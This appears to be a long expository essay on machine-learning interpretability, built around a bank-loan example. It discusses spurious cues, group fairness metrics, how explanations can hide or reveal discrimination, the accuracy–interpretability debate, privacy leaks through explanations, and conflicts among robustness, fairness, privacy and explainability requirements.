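Interpretation can also help make models more robust by showing that a model relies on a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data for a reason that may not hold elsewhere. Suppose a factory closed in one town while the bank was collecting its records, and many borrowers there defaulted. The network learns to refuse applicants from that postcode. After the factory reopens, the refusals become mistakes, but a test on more records from the old period would not reveal them. An analyst who found how heavily the network relied on the postcode could predict the failure. Testing could also reveal it if someone thought to include applicants from after the reopening.

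Lee and colleagues discuss a well-known case from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Models could often get the answer right from only one of the two sentences, because the popular datasets contained accidental clues. Researchers discovered this by experimenting with the data, without looking inside any model. But Srikanth and Rudinger later showed that models trained on both sentences don't necessarily use the one-sentence clues. Experiments on a dataset can show that a clue is available, but researchers have to study the model to find out whether it uses that clue.

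*Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) turns this into a training procedure. After the initial training, LIME highlights features that look spurious. The developers then mask those features or penalise the model's sensitivity to them, add adversarial training, and repeat until the measures of robustness and interpretability stabilise. Deciding which features are spurious is the difficult step, because LIME can show that the postcode affected a refusal, but recognising that it shouldn't have requires knowing about the factory.

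Concept bottleneck models make such corrections easier because their intermediate steps have names. Lee and colleagues cite a model that assessed knee arthritis from X-rays and performed significantly better after experts intervened on it. But the method needs concepts chosen by experts, and these don't transfer easily to other tasks.

According to *SoK*, malware authors can evade detection while hiding the features they used to do it, so the survey recommends testing explanations under attack as well as checking their faithfulness. Developers can similarly hide bias in their own models.

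Interpretability tools for large language models are not yet dependable. Lee and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders can help when spurious features are simple, but often fail on data unlike what they were trained on. In one experiment, a feature for refusing harmful requests, found in text formatted as a chat, did not carry over to ordinary web text. Spurious cues do the most harm on unfamiliar data, so an engineer who relied on such a feature would have trouble noticing them there.

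## Fairness: whether understanding a model reveals discrimination

If the bank's network refuses everyone from one postcode, it may become less accurate when the local factory reopens. The refusals may also be unfair, for instance if most members of an ethnic minority live there. Many researchers hope that understanding a model will reveal such discrimination. Whether it does depends partly on what counts as discrimination.

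### Two measures of group fairness

Group fairness requires some rate to be equal across groups of people. Let G be an applicant's group, either A or B. Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the bank approves the loan, and Y = 1 that the applicant would repay it. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay:

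P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

A stricter version, equalized odds, also requires equal approval rates among the people who would default.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, 600 in A and 300 in B would repay, and the bank approves exactly those 900 people. It satisfies equal opportunity but misses demographic parity by 30 percentage points. Someone who thinks the repayment rates differ because of past injustice may still call this unfair, while someone who holds the bank responsible only for its own mistakes will not. Equal opportunity is harder to measure than demographic parity because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

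### The argument that interpretability exposes discrimination

The usual argument for using interpretability to check fairness, as Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped to do, has three premises:

1. If a model discriminates, there are traces of this in how it makes decisions.
2. Interpretability exposes those traces.
3. People who have seen the traces can correct the model.

Sometimes all three hold. In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) trained language models to predict people's medical occupations from short biographies. In one experiment, they altered the training data so that every nurse and psychologist was a woman and every surgeon, dentist and physician was a man. Feature attribution then gave high scores to words such as "she", "her" and "Mrs", which showed that the models were relying on gender. When the researchers replaced names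 and gendered words with neutral ones, the score for recognising male nurses rose from 0 to 61.5 out of 100.

The bias was easy to find in this case because it was crude, nobody was trying to hide it, and the clue was a visible word. Anyone who tested the model on male nurses would also have noticed the problem without an explanation, because its score on them was 0.

### A readable rule with an invisible gap

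Suppose the bank replaces its network with a single rule that refuses applicants from the flagged postcode and approves everyone else. Each group has 1,000 applicants, and 10% of group A and 70% of group B live in that postcode.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Live in the flagged postcode | 100 | 700 |
| Approved | 900 (90%) | 300 (30%) |

The demographic parity gap is 60 percentage points. The equal opportunity gap depends on who would repay. It is also 60 points if people who would repay are equally common in every postcode, but zero if everyone in the flagged postcode would default and everyone else would repay.

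The model is very easy to interpret, but reading its rule does not reveal the gap, because the rule never mentions the group. The gap depends on both the rule and where people live, and the model contains only the rule. An analyst with a list of decisions and each applicant's group could quickly calculate the gap, even for a network she could not inspect.

Teodorescu and colleagues call the policy of ignoring protected attributes such as race "fairness through unawareness", and warn that it can mislead. The postcode rule satisfies this policy completely. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) cite legal scholars who say that correlated variables make bias hard to detect and prevent even in a completely transparent model.

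The postcode is itself a trace of discrimination, but only somebody who already knows who lives there will recognise it as one. Interpretability is more useful after the analyst has found the gap. The rule has only one line, so she knows the cause immediately and can delete it. With the network, she would know that something was wrong but would have to search thousands of weights for the cause.

Deleting an input may not stop a network from using the information it held, because the network can often reconstruct it from other inputs. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, studied four datasets on income, law students, intensive care and reoffending. In all four, they could predict people's race or sex from the other features much better than chance.

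Outcome tests also differ in what they detect. A paired test shows whether a model reacts to the name on an application. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) ran one by giving language models identical résumés under different names, following a well-known study of racial discrimination by employers. The postcode rule would pass this kind of test, since changing an applicant's name doesn't change her address. Comparing approval rates between groups would catch the rule, but the bank would need to know each applicant's group, which is often sensitive information. The comparison also would not show whether there was a good reason for the gap.

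### Explanations that conceal discrimination

The claim that interpretability exposes discrimination is weakest for post-hoc explanations, because a company can manipulate them to hide it. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this with LIME and SHAP. They built classifiers that decided purely by race or gender, then modified them to keep discriminating against real people but show no bias on the artificial cases that both methods use to test a model.

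They used three datasets: 6,172 defendants in Florida whom the COMPAS software scored for risk of reoffending, 1,994 US communities with their crime rates, and 1,000 German loan applicants. After the modification, LIME ranked an irrelevant feature as most important in every test case from the first two datasets and in 91% of the German cases. SHAP did the same in 84% of the COMPAS cases, 100% of the communities and 85% of the German cases. When the researchers used two irrelevant features instead of one, the modification worked less often on SHAP, in 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities.

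LIME could be fooled without changing any decisions in the test data, while fooling SHAP changed between 9% and 25% of them. In both cases, most people got the same discriminatory decision as before, so comparing outcomes across groups would easily have exposed the classifiers as discriminatory. The experiments prove that concealment is possible, but they don't show how often companies attempt it, and they don't cover methods that examine a model's internals.

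A dishonest company could also keep its model unchanged and choose an explanation that makes it look fairer. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) use the title term to mean promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. They wrote software to find short lists of if-then rules that imitate a model's decisions but have a smaller demographic parity gap. The company could show an auditor the best of these lists as an account of how its model works.

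One model used US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and its predictions had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The software found a rule list that agreed with the model on 90.8% of people but had a gap of 5.8 points. In an audit of feature importance, gender ranked second for the model and last for the list. On criminal records from Florida, the gap between racial groups was 17 points for the model and 8 for the list, although the list agreed with the model on only 74.8% of people.

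Explaining single decisions was even easier. The researchers took 2,634 women whom the census model had classified as low earners and for whom the data showed a gap among similar people. For each woman, the software found a rule list that gave the same answer as the model but had no gap among similar people. Many explanations can fit a single decision because each has to match so little of the model's behaviour.

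Teodorescu and colleagues use "fairwashing" more broadly, to include tools that wrongly present a model as unbiased without anyone intending it. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that the problem is structural because observational data cannot establish whether explanations are fair without assumptions about causes, and that this limits every post-hoc method that treats the model as a closed box. If they are right, improving LIME will not be enough to solve the problem.

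### Explanations that are less faithful for some groups

A rule list can agree with a model nine times out of ten and still halve the apparent gap, because its mistakes may fall mostly on one group. Balagopalan and colleagues prove a simple relation. Let M(x) be the model's decision for applicant x and E(x) the decision that the explanation predicts, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Then

gap(E) − gap(M) = mean of E(x) − M(x) in group A, minus the same mean in group B

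where each gap is group A's approval rate minus group B's. The proof is to write E(x) as M(x) plus an error, average over each group and subtract.

Suppose group B makes up a tenth of the bank's applicants, and the model again approves 90% of group A and 30% of group B. An explanation predicts every decision about group A correctly. For group B, it predicts all the real approvals but also wrongly predicts approval for another 40% of the group. The explanation is right about 96% of all applicants, but it implies approval rates of 90% and 70%, a gap of 20 points when the real gap is 60.

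This can happen without any dishonesty. The formula also shows that a correct gap doesn't guarantee a good explanation. An explanation could be wrong about 40% of group B and still reproduce the gap exactly, because mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals can cancel out.

Balagopalan and colleagues measured how often this kind of inequality arises. On each of four datasets, they trained a neural network and a simpler logistic regression model, then explained both with LIME, SHAP and two methods that imitate the whole model. The largest gap came from using LIME on the network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam. LIME's explanations matched that network's predictions 21.4 percentage points less often for one racial group than on average. On the income data, the difference between men and women was 20.6 points. The corresponding gaps on the intensive care and reoffending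 data were below 3 points, and the gaps for logistic regression were small on all four datasets. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority.

SHAP had no gaps when its explanations used every feature, as its mathematics guarantees. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer features, and LIME's gaps also grew as its explanations got shorter. This is a problem because people find short explanations easier to follow.

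The remedies they tried only partly worked. Refitting LIME with extra weight on the cases it had got wrong reduced the gaps for networks on three of the four datasets. Balancing the groups in the training data mostly did not help decision-tree explanations.

In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) compared groups on more aspects of explanation quality: fidelity, stability, consistency (whether repeating the method gives the same explanation) and sparsity (how many features an explanation uses). They applied six explanation methods to two types of model on three datasets. Of 162 comparisons, 18.5% showed a statistically significant difference between groups. At least one significant difference appeared in 56% of the 36 combinations of method, model and dataset.

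At the usual threshold of 5%, about eight results would be significant by chance alone; the study found 30. Eleven of those concerned sparsity, and Dai and colleagues say that unequal sparsity isn't necessarily a fault, because the model may actually use more features for one group. For fidelity, 13 of 54 comparisons were significant. Unequal faithfulness is therefore fairly common but far from universal, and both studies found it more often or more severely with neural networks.

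The practical effect of fidelity gaps is less certain. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations, and found that larger gaps led to larger differences in how accurately the officer judged men and women. They estimated that more than 200 of the roughly 60,000 people who apply to US law schools each year could get a wrong decision for this reason. But they took their assumptions about human behaviour from studies of a different task, and they call for tests with real users.

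Equal faithfulness might not be enough either. Popoola and Sheppard distinguish it from epistemic fairness, which means that all groups are equally able to understand explanations and act on them. A perfectly accurate explanation in dense financial English would help some of the bank's applicants more than others.

### Whether simple models are fairer

The bank could avoid unfaithful explanations by using a model simple enough to read. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue that this reduces fairness as well as accuracy. In their setup, an applicant's true merit depends on a set of features and not on group membership, but fewer members of the disadvantaged group have the features that lead to high merit. A simple rule, such as a short decision tree, uses only some of the features and gives all applicants who match on them the same average score.

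For example, suppose 200 people with clean credit records apply for loans, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Eighty people in group A and 40 in group B have been in their job for more than five years. Each of them has a 90% chance of repaying, and everyone else has a 50% chance. A simple rule that ignores time in the job gives all 200 people a score of 0.74.

If the bank can afford only 40 loans, it has to choose among these people at random. On average, half the loans go to group B and 74% of borrowers repay. If the bank instead lends to the 40 members of group B with long-held jobs, 90% repay. This improves both of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's measures, the average merit of the people accepted and the disadvantaged group's share of them. They prove that for every simple rule that groups together people of different merit, some more complex rule does at least as well on both measures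 however many people the bank accepts, and strictly better on both for some number.

The theorem does not imply that the bank would become fairer just by looking at the missing feature. If the bank in the example used that feature and chose by lot among the 120 people with long-held jobs, 90% of borrowers would repay, but group B's share would fall from a half to a third. The rule that improves both measures prefers members of group B to equally qualified members of group A, and many people would object to that.

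Their other result seems more troubling for simple models. When the bank knows how long applicants have been in their jobs, knowing their group as well does not help it predict repayment. If it ignores time in the job, group membership does help, because the average chance of repayment is 82% in group A and 66% in group B. A bank that cares only about accuracy then has a reason to discriminate that it did not have before.

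Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a similar pattern in a field experiment by Agan and Starr on US rules that stop employers from asking about criminal records. The racial gap in employer callbacks grew after the rules took effect. One interpretation is that employers used race as a substitute for the record they could no longer see.

None of this applies to interpretability in general. A post-hoc explanation doesn't change the decisions, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that simplification is only one way to make a model interpretable. A simple rule that explicitly used group membership would also be easy to detect. The result mainly undermines the assumption that a bank will make its decisions fairer by giving up some accuracy for a simple model.

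### Training for fairness and training for explainability

Brandl and colleagues tested whether fairness and explainability tend to improve together, even if neither guarantees the other. Using the unaltered medical biographies and cases from the European Court of Human Rights, they trained models with five methods meant to improve fairness and three meant to improve explainability. The explainability methods make a model select a few words or paragraphs and base its answer only on those.

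They measured fairness by how well a model performed for each group, comparing men with women in the biographies and Eastern European states with the rest in the court cases. They measured explainability by how faithful the explanations were and how well they matched passages marked as relevant. People marked these passages in the biographies, while those in the court cases were marked automatically.

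Improving fairness did not reliably improve explainability, or vice versa. On the biographies, the most successful fairness method cut the difference between men and women from 2.0 points to 1.0, but agreement with the human annotators fell from 52.0% to 49.4%. On the court cases, one explainability method raised agreement from 48.8% to 57.1%, but all three explainability methods lowered the score of the worse-off group on both datasets.

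In *From Interpretability to Control*, a review of six years of papers from a workshop on trustworthy language technology, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) treat this result as part of a wider move towards studying such properties together. The result is fairly narrow, however, because Brandl and colleagues used only English texts, one family of models and no human readers. They also did not test whether explanations help an auditor find discrimination. Explanations could do so even if training for explainability does not make models fairer.

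### Biases inside language models

So far, outcome tests have been better than explanations at revealing discrimination. The best counterargument is that outcome tests can only detect biases that affect the outcomes somebody has tested. Gupta and colleagues argue that tests of outputs systematically underestimate what is latent in a model, and that evaluators should routinely examine its internal representations too.

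One way to look for discrimination inside a model is to use a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict a property such as gender from the model's activations. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that fairness measures based on internal representations do not match those based on outputs. They take this as a reason to use probes, but the mismatch also makes probe results hard to interpret.

A successful probe shows that information about gender is present in a model, but not that the model uses it, or uses it to anyone's disadvantage. In Brandl and colleagues' experiments with biographies, a probe identified gender with 93.2% accuracy in the ordinary model and 65.4% in the model trained on gender-neutral text. Yet the gender-neutral model had the largest performance difference between men and women, at 4.2 points. The probe was 96.0% accurate on the model with the smallest difference,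 1.0 point.

A stronger version of the reply is that a bias may have no effect in a simple test but appear in real use. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) supports this. The researchers asked language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, to choose which job applicants to interview. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10%, significant racial and gender biases appeared, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%.

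They then removed the bias by editing the models' activations. They looked for directions in the activations that correlate with race or gender. If **h** is the list of activations, **v** such a direction with length 1 and c a fixed neutral value, an edit of this kind replaces **h** with

**h**′ = **h** − (**h**·**v**)**v** + c**v**

After this edit, the component of **h** along **v** is the same for every applicant, and the rest of **h** is unchanged. The researchers found their directions with a simple artificial dataset, but the edit also worked in the realistic hiring scenarios. The remaining differences were typically below 1% and always below 2.5%, and the models performed their task almost as well as before.

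*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) found much less transfer. The researchers located representations of race in models that were making university admissions decisions, and reduced bias by editing those representations. They then used the same representations to try to reduce bias in other decisions, including hiring. Transfer was limited in Gemma and weaker still in LLaMA 3.2, where neither of their two editing methods meaningfully reduced bias in the new settings. They concluded that the representations are specific to the type of decision, and that developers will probably have to tailor the correction to each type.

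The two papers used different models, tasks and ways of finding the directions, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the disagreement. Both are from 2025, and newer models may behave differently. The more successful paper gives more support to the third premise of the usual argument than to the second. Its researchers discovered the bias by comparing interview rates under realistic conditions, without looking inside the models, and interpretability then gave them a way to correct it.

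Such an edit could not fix the bank's postcode rule, because the rule contains no representation of the group to remove. If the bank used a language model to assess loans, it could try editing the model's representation of race, but it would still have to compare approval rates on its own applications before and after the edit to find out whether it had worked.

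## Whether all the requirements can be met at once

A bank that changes its loan model to meet one requirement may make it worse at another. For example, adversarial training can make a model more robust, and removing an input that causes discrimination can make it fairer, but either change can also make the model less accurate. Some conflicts follow from the requirements themselves, so no future method will remove them. Others come from the techniques engineers currently use, and better techniques might avoid them.

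### Whether readable models predict less well

Many people assume that a model has to be complicated to be accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman took this view in 2001, giving decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction (quoted in Rudin, 2025, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*). DARPA, the US military's research agency, drew the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as a graph when it announced a programme on explainable AI. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, later criticised the graph in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), pointing out that no data went into it and its axes have no units.

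Rudin calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off. Her claim mainly concerns tabular data, where each row is a case and each column a meaningful feature, as in the bank's loan records. The best-known evidence comes from a 2018 competition run by the US credit-scoring company FICO, in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan default and then explain it. One team submitted a readable model instead and won a prize.

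*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares several models on the competition's data. An eight-layer neural network classified about 72.2% of test cases correctly, logistic regression about 73.1%, and the readable model about 73.8%. The results varied by around two percentage points between test sets, so the readable model was about as accurate as the other two. A decision tree with only seven endpoints was right about 72% of the time. The data seem to cover an unusually risky group of borrowers, so the bank could get different results with its own applicants.

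The theoretical argument starts from what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same murder. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Let L(f) be the error rate of model f, and f* the best model available. The Rashomon set contains every model with

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

where θ is a small tolerance, such as one percentage point. Now suppose that every complex model has a simple one within distance δ, where distance measures how much two models' predictions differ. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain everything within δ of some complex model, it must contain that model's simple neighbour. The neighbour is then both simple and accurate.

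The argument depends on a large Rashomon set and on simple models that can approximate complex ones. Rudin and colleagues argue that noisy outcomes tend to produce large sets. Noise makes it easier to overfit, or learn accidents of the training data, so analysts tend to use simpler models. A larger share of these models perform about equally well.

Noise can make detail in a model less useful. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 30% chance of defaulting and another 100 have a 40% chance. A model that distinguishes the groups and a model that lumps them together should both predict that everyone will repay, and both will be right about 130 people on average. If the features determined exactly who would repay, ignoring a relevant one would reduce accuracy. Even with noise, though, the simpler model gives worse probabilities, which would matter if the bank used them to set interest rates.

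A good simple model may exist and still be hard to find. Rudin describes the search as

min over f of [ share of training cases f gets wrong + λ · size(f) ]

where size might be the number of endings in a tree. With λ = 0.01, the search adds an ending only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Problems of this kind are computationally hard, and common tree-building methods don't solve them exactly. Rudin argues that Breiman mistook the weakness of his own 1984 method for a weakness of decision trees. Newer software found the seven-ending tree in 8.1 seconds. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets, nevertheless found that methods that explicitly optimise for sparse structure take significantly longer to train.

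Rudin also has a broader idea of simplicity than Breiman apparently had. She includes generalised additive models, which fit a separate curve for each feature and add up the results. Such a model can represent a risk of reoffending that falls with age and then levels off, which a linear model cannot. On one leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), a tuned and combined set of linear models won only 19% of its comparisons with other methods. This is evidence against linear models, but it doesn't show that all models people can read perform poorly.

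Recent comparisons with stronger models are mixed. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine, a readable kind of additive model. Its chance of ranking a random person with the condition above a random person without it was 0.843, compared with 0.844 for the best alternative, a tabular foundation model. This is a large network trained in advance to make predictions from new tables. It took more than 19 minutes to score the 88,413 people in the test set, while the explainable boosting machine took 0.1 seconds.

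*TabTune* (2025), however, reports that tabular foundation models are typically two to four percentage points more accurate than boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. For a bank, this could mean 20 to 40 more correct predictions per 1,000 applicants. Readable models that only match boosted trees would then be less accurate than tabular foundation models.

On noisy tabular data, there is therefore often no trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, but this isn't guaranteed. For such cases, Rudin's 2018 paper sensibly proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. The bank would then have to show how much accuracy it gains from its network.

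She also thinks interpretability can improve accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more but would not show up in a comparison on a fixed dataset.

### Large neural networks

The argument is much weaker for the large networks that process images and text. Rudin accepts in her 2025 paper that very complex networks dominate computer vision and language processing. She attributes this to a lack of noise. A picture that contains a chair always contains a chair, so the Rashomon effect may be smaller.

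That explanation fits image classification better than language. Language models learn by predicting the next word, and many different words can follow the same sentence. A more likely reason is that the argument's other premise fails. Nobody knows of a class of readable models that predicts nearly as well as a leading language model, so even a very large set of good models may contain no readable one.

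Some neural networks are partly interpretable. Rudin describes an image classifier that identifies a bird by comparing its head, throat and feathers with parts of training photographs, and is about as accurate as the network it is based on. *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (2025) describes a language model whose prediction from a medical record is a sum of separate contributions. On a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the models find positive cases, this design lowered the score by 0.02 and 0.03 on two datasets and did not lower it on a third. In both designs people can see how the last step combines the evidence, but the network that assesses each piece of evidence remains opaque.

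A more ambitious approach is to force most of a language model's weights to be zero during training, so that each unit has few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that this made the circuits for simple tasks about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with similar predictive performance. For a model of a given size, more zeros make it easier to understand but less capable. Larger models improve this tradeoff.

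According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it is still hard to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and sparse training needs substantially more computing power than dense training. DeepSeek-R1 has thousands of times as many weights. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) likewise concludes that intrinsically interpretable language models typically do worse than black-box models on large, complex tasks.

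Such tasks currently involve a real trade-off, though nobody has proved that it is permanent. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best average outcomes, even if it is opaque. This argument applies only where the opaque model is better, so it does not apply to the loan competition.

### How explanations give away a model

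Explanations can also conflict with privacy, because they release information. Suppose the bank scores applicants with a secret linear formula that has 20 inputs:

s(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

A rival can submit made-up applications and see their scores. She first sets every input to zero, which reveals b. She then sets one input at a time to 1 and leaves the others at zero. Each score is b plus one weight, so subtracting b gives the weight. This takes 21 queries, and fewer are not enough in general, because the formula has 21 unknowns and each score gives one equation.

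Now suppose the bank explains each score by also returning its gradient. The rival can then recover the whole formula with one query. The gradient of a linear formula is its list of weights, so the query reveals all 20. If the score is 50 and the weighted inputs add up to 38, b must be 12.

Withholding explanations would not have protected the formula for long, since 21 queries are not many. It would help only if the bank also limited queries or returned less precise answers. Explanations make a bigger difference for models with many more inputs. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) proves that an algorithm can recover a certain kind of two-layer neural network from its gradients, and that the number of queries it needs does not depend on the number of inputs. In the paper's experiments, reconstruction also took far fewer queries with gradients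 than with predictions alone.

Telling applicants what to change can reveal just as much about the model. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe a result by Otto and colleagues about counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change that would reverse a decision. If "smallest" means the shortest straight-line distance, one explanation is enough to recover a linear classifier. The shortest route to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, and that direction gives the relative sizes of the weights. If the distance is instead the sum of the changes to each input, an attacker needs one more explanation than there are inputs, which is again 21 for a model with 20 inputs.

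All this threatens the bank's trade secrets; borrowers' privacy is a separate issue. If the bank published its scorecard, the scorecard would no longer be a secret to protect. Rudin observes that companies can profit from keeping black boxes proprietary, so some of the conflict between explanation and secrecy comes from their business model.

### How explanations give away people

Explanations can also reveal information about the people in the training data. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to find out whether a model was trained on a particular person's record. At the bank, a successful attack would show that the person had taken out a loan there.

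Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, found that gradient-based explanations can leak a significant amount of information about whether a record was in the training data. These explanations reveal how close an input is to the model's decision boundary, and that distance can differ between records used in training and other records. Cresswell notes that attackers can also exploit LIME, because the simple model it fits around a person may differ depending on whether that person was in the training data.

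Publishing a readable model can also expose its training data. A decision tree may include a count of the training cases that reached each endpoint. Vidal and Ferry report that researchers with full access to a random forest, which combines many trees, could in realistic cases reconstruct its training data exactly or almost exactly. A bank that published such a forest for transparency could therefore expose its customers' records.

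The usual protection is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect what a procedure releases. A training procedure M is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set of possible results S and every two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including a borrower's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. To achieve this, engineers usually limit the size of each person's contribution to every training step and then add random noise.

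The noise added in private training can make explanations less faithful. Cresswell cites experiments by Saifullah and colleagues in which faithfulness deteriorated severely across many kinds of model and data. The cause is not obvious, because an explanation only has to match the trained model, including the effects of the noise. One possible reason is that private training gives networks less smooth decision boundaries, which LIME's linear approximation would fit poorly.

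Private training also does not protect the applicant whose result the bank has to explain. The bank could add noise to the explanation, but an applicant who asked twice might then get two different sets of reasons. She needs this protection only if other people see the explanation, since she already knows her own income.

Interpretability can also help privacy. A decision tree uses only the features along the path an application takes, so the bank's three-level tree needs at most three facts about each applicant, while the bank's neural network needs every input for every applicant. Vidal and Ferry connect this difference to the GDPR's requirement to use only necessary data.

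### Cresswell's survey of conflicts

Cresswell's 2025 survey covers fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification, which means measuring how confident a model should be. Cresswell found that pursuing any one of these five requirements can harm any of the other four.

Some conflicts between the requirements have a clear mechanism. Private training limits the influence of records with unusually large gradients. These often come from small groups that the model predicts badly, so privacy can widen the difference in accuracy between groups. Training for fairness can harm privacy by making a model give more weight to a small group and memorise its members, which makes them easier targets for membership inference. Robustness can harm privacy as well. Song and colleagues tested six defences against adversarial examples, and all six made membership inference more successful.

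Cresswell infers from all 20 that negative interactions are "commonplace and pervasive". He argues that his survey's narrow scope strengthens this conclusion, because he mostly considered one technique for each requirement and still found harm everywhere.

The inference is weak, because Cresswell looked for negative cases and needed only one per direction. Suppose harm occurred in just 5% of the settings that researchers study, and the literature covered 100 independent settings for each direction. The chance of finding at least one harmful case in all 20 directions would be

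(1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰)²⁰ ≈ 0.89

so a complete set would be likely even though harm was rare. With only 20 settings per direction, the chance would fall to about 1 in 7,000. Limiting the search to one technique therefore does provide some evidence, but less when the technique is popular. Adversarial training and differentially private training are the standard methods in their areas, so Cresswell had many studies to choose from.

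The harms also differ in kind. His example of explainability harming robustness is that tiny changes to an input can change an explanation while the prediction stays the same. This does not show that explaining a model makes it less robust, since running LIME on a finished network changes none of its predictions. His examples of explainability harming fairness are explanations that are unfaithful for some groups and explanations that hide bias. These also leave the decisions unchanged unless people act on the explanations.

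Cresswell acknowledges that positive interactions exist but leaves them out because he is interested in managing risk. Liu and colleagues list both positive and negative interactions. As a positive example, they cite a proof that a common method of robust training makes gradients align with the inputs.

Whether a change helps or harms can even depend on the threat. By Cresswell's own account, fairness training can protect a model against standard membership inference attacks but make it more vulnerable to attacks that take group membership into account. The bank cannot tell from a count of harmful cases which effect matters more to it.

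To find out how common conflicts are, researchers would have to choose settings without knowing the results, then measure both benefits and harms. Cresswell's proposed benchmarks, which would test each method against many requirements, could provide this data. He advises developers to rank the relevant requirements before building a system and to test all of them after changing any one, which is sound advice even if conflicts turn out to be uncommon.

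### Requirements as demands for invariance

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, offer a general account of why requirements conflict. They describe each requirement as a demand that a model's behaviour stay the same, or invariant, under certain changes:

- Fairness requires invariance when a protected attribute such as race changes.
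- Privacy requires it when one person's record enters or leaves the training data.
- Robustness requires it when the environment changes, for instance when a recession begins.
- Explainability requires it under irrelevant changes to the input, along with a predictable response to relevant ones.

Accuracy on existing data can conflict with fairness and robustness, because a model can improve its accuracy by using any correlation that helps. While the local factory is closed, the postcode makes the bank's network more accurate, but fairness and robustness may both require the network to ignore it.

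Binkyte and colleagues propose using causal models, which represent what affects what as a graph of arrows, to reconcile the requirements. Suppose a borrower's ethnicity is associated with their postcode, and losing a job at the factory affects repayment. A graph could separate these routes, so the bank could block the influence of ethnicity and keep the information about jobs. A general penalty for unequal approval rates would suppress both.

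They illustrate the idea with 6,000 simulated patients, some of whom are readmitted to hospital within 30 days. Age affects readmission in three ways: directly, through laboratory results, and through insurance type. Only the route through laboratory results counts as legitimate. The hospital also affects readmission through its policies, and leaves misleading artefacts in the data.

Adding noise to every input to protect privacy reduced accuracy, and an attacker could still infer patients' insurance from the laboratory results. A fairness penalty weakened both the legitimate and the unfair influence of age. The causal model used only the laboratory results and the hospital, and did best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. A method that used less causal knowledge, but was trained on data from more varied hospitals, was the most robust.

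The simulation shows that knowing the causes can let one change help meet several requirements. The unfair effect of age passes through insurance, which is also the private information the attacker wants, so ignoring insurance helps both fairness and privacy. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap is a feature of their example. They also gave the causal model the true graph, tested only one set of numerical assumptions, and let only the causal model use the hospital's identity directly. This last advantage may partly explain the causal model's accuracy, which is otherwise surprising because age and insurance affect readmission in the simulated data.

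Two of its wins follow from how the scores are defined. The explainability score is the share of variation in the predictions that comes from laboratory results and the hospital, so a model with no other inputs must get a perfect score, as Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge. The fairness score has the same problem. It measures how much predictions change when the insurance type changes, and a model that doesn't use insurance type as an input will make the same prediction either way.

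The framework's definition of explainability also doesn't require anyone to understand how a model works. A neural network with a million weights would get a perfect score if its only inputs were the laboratory results and the hospital, even if nobody knew what it did with them. We can therefore learn little about interpretability from the framework.

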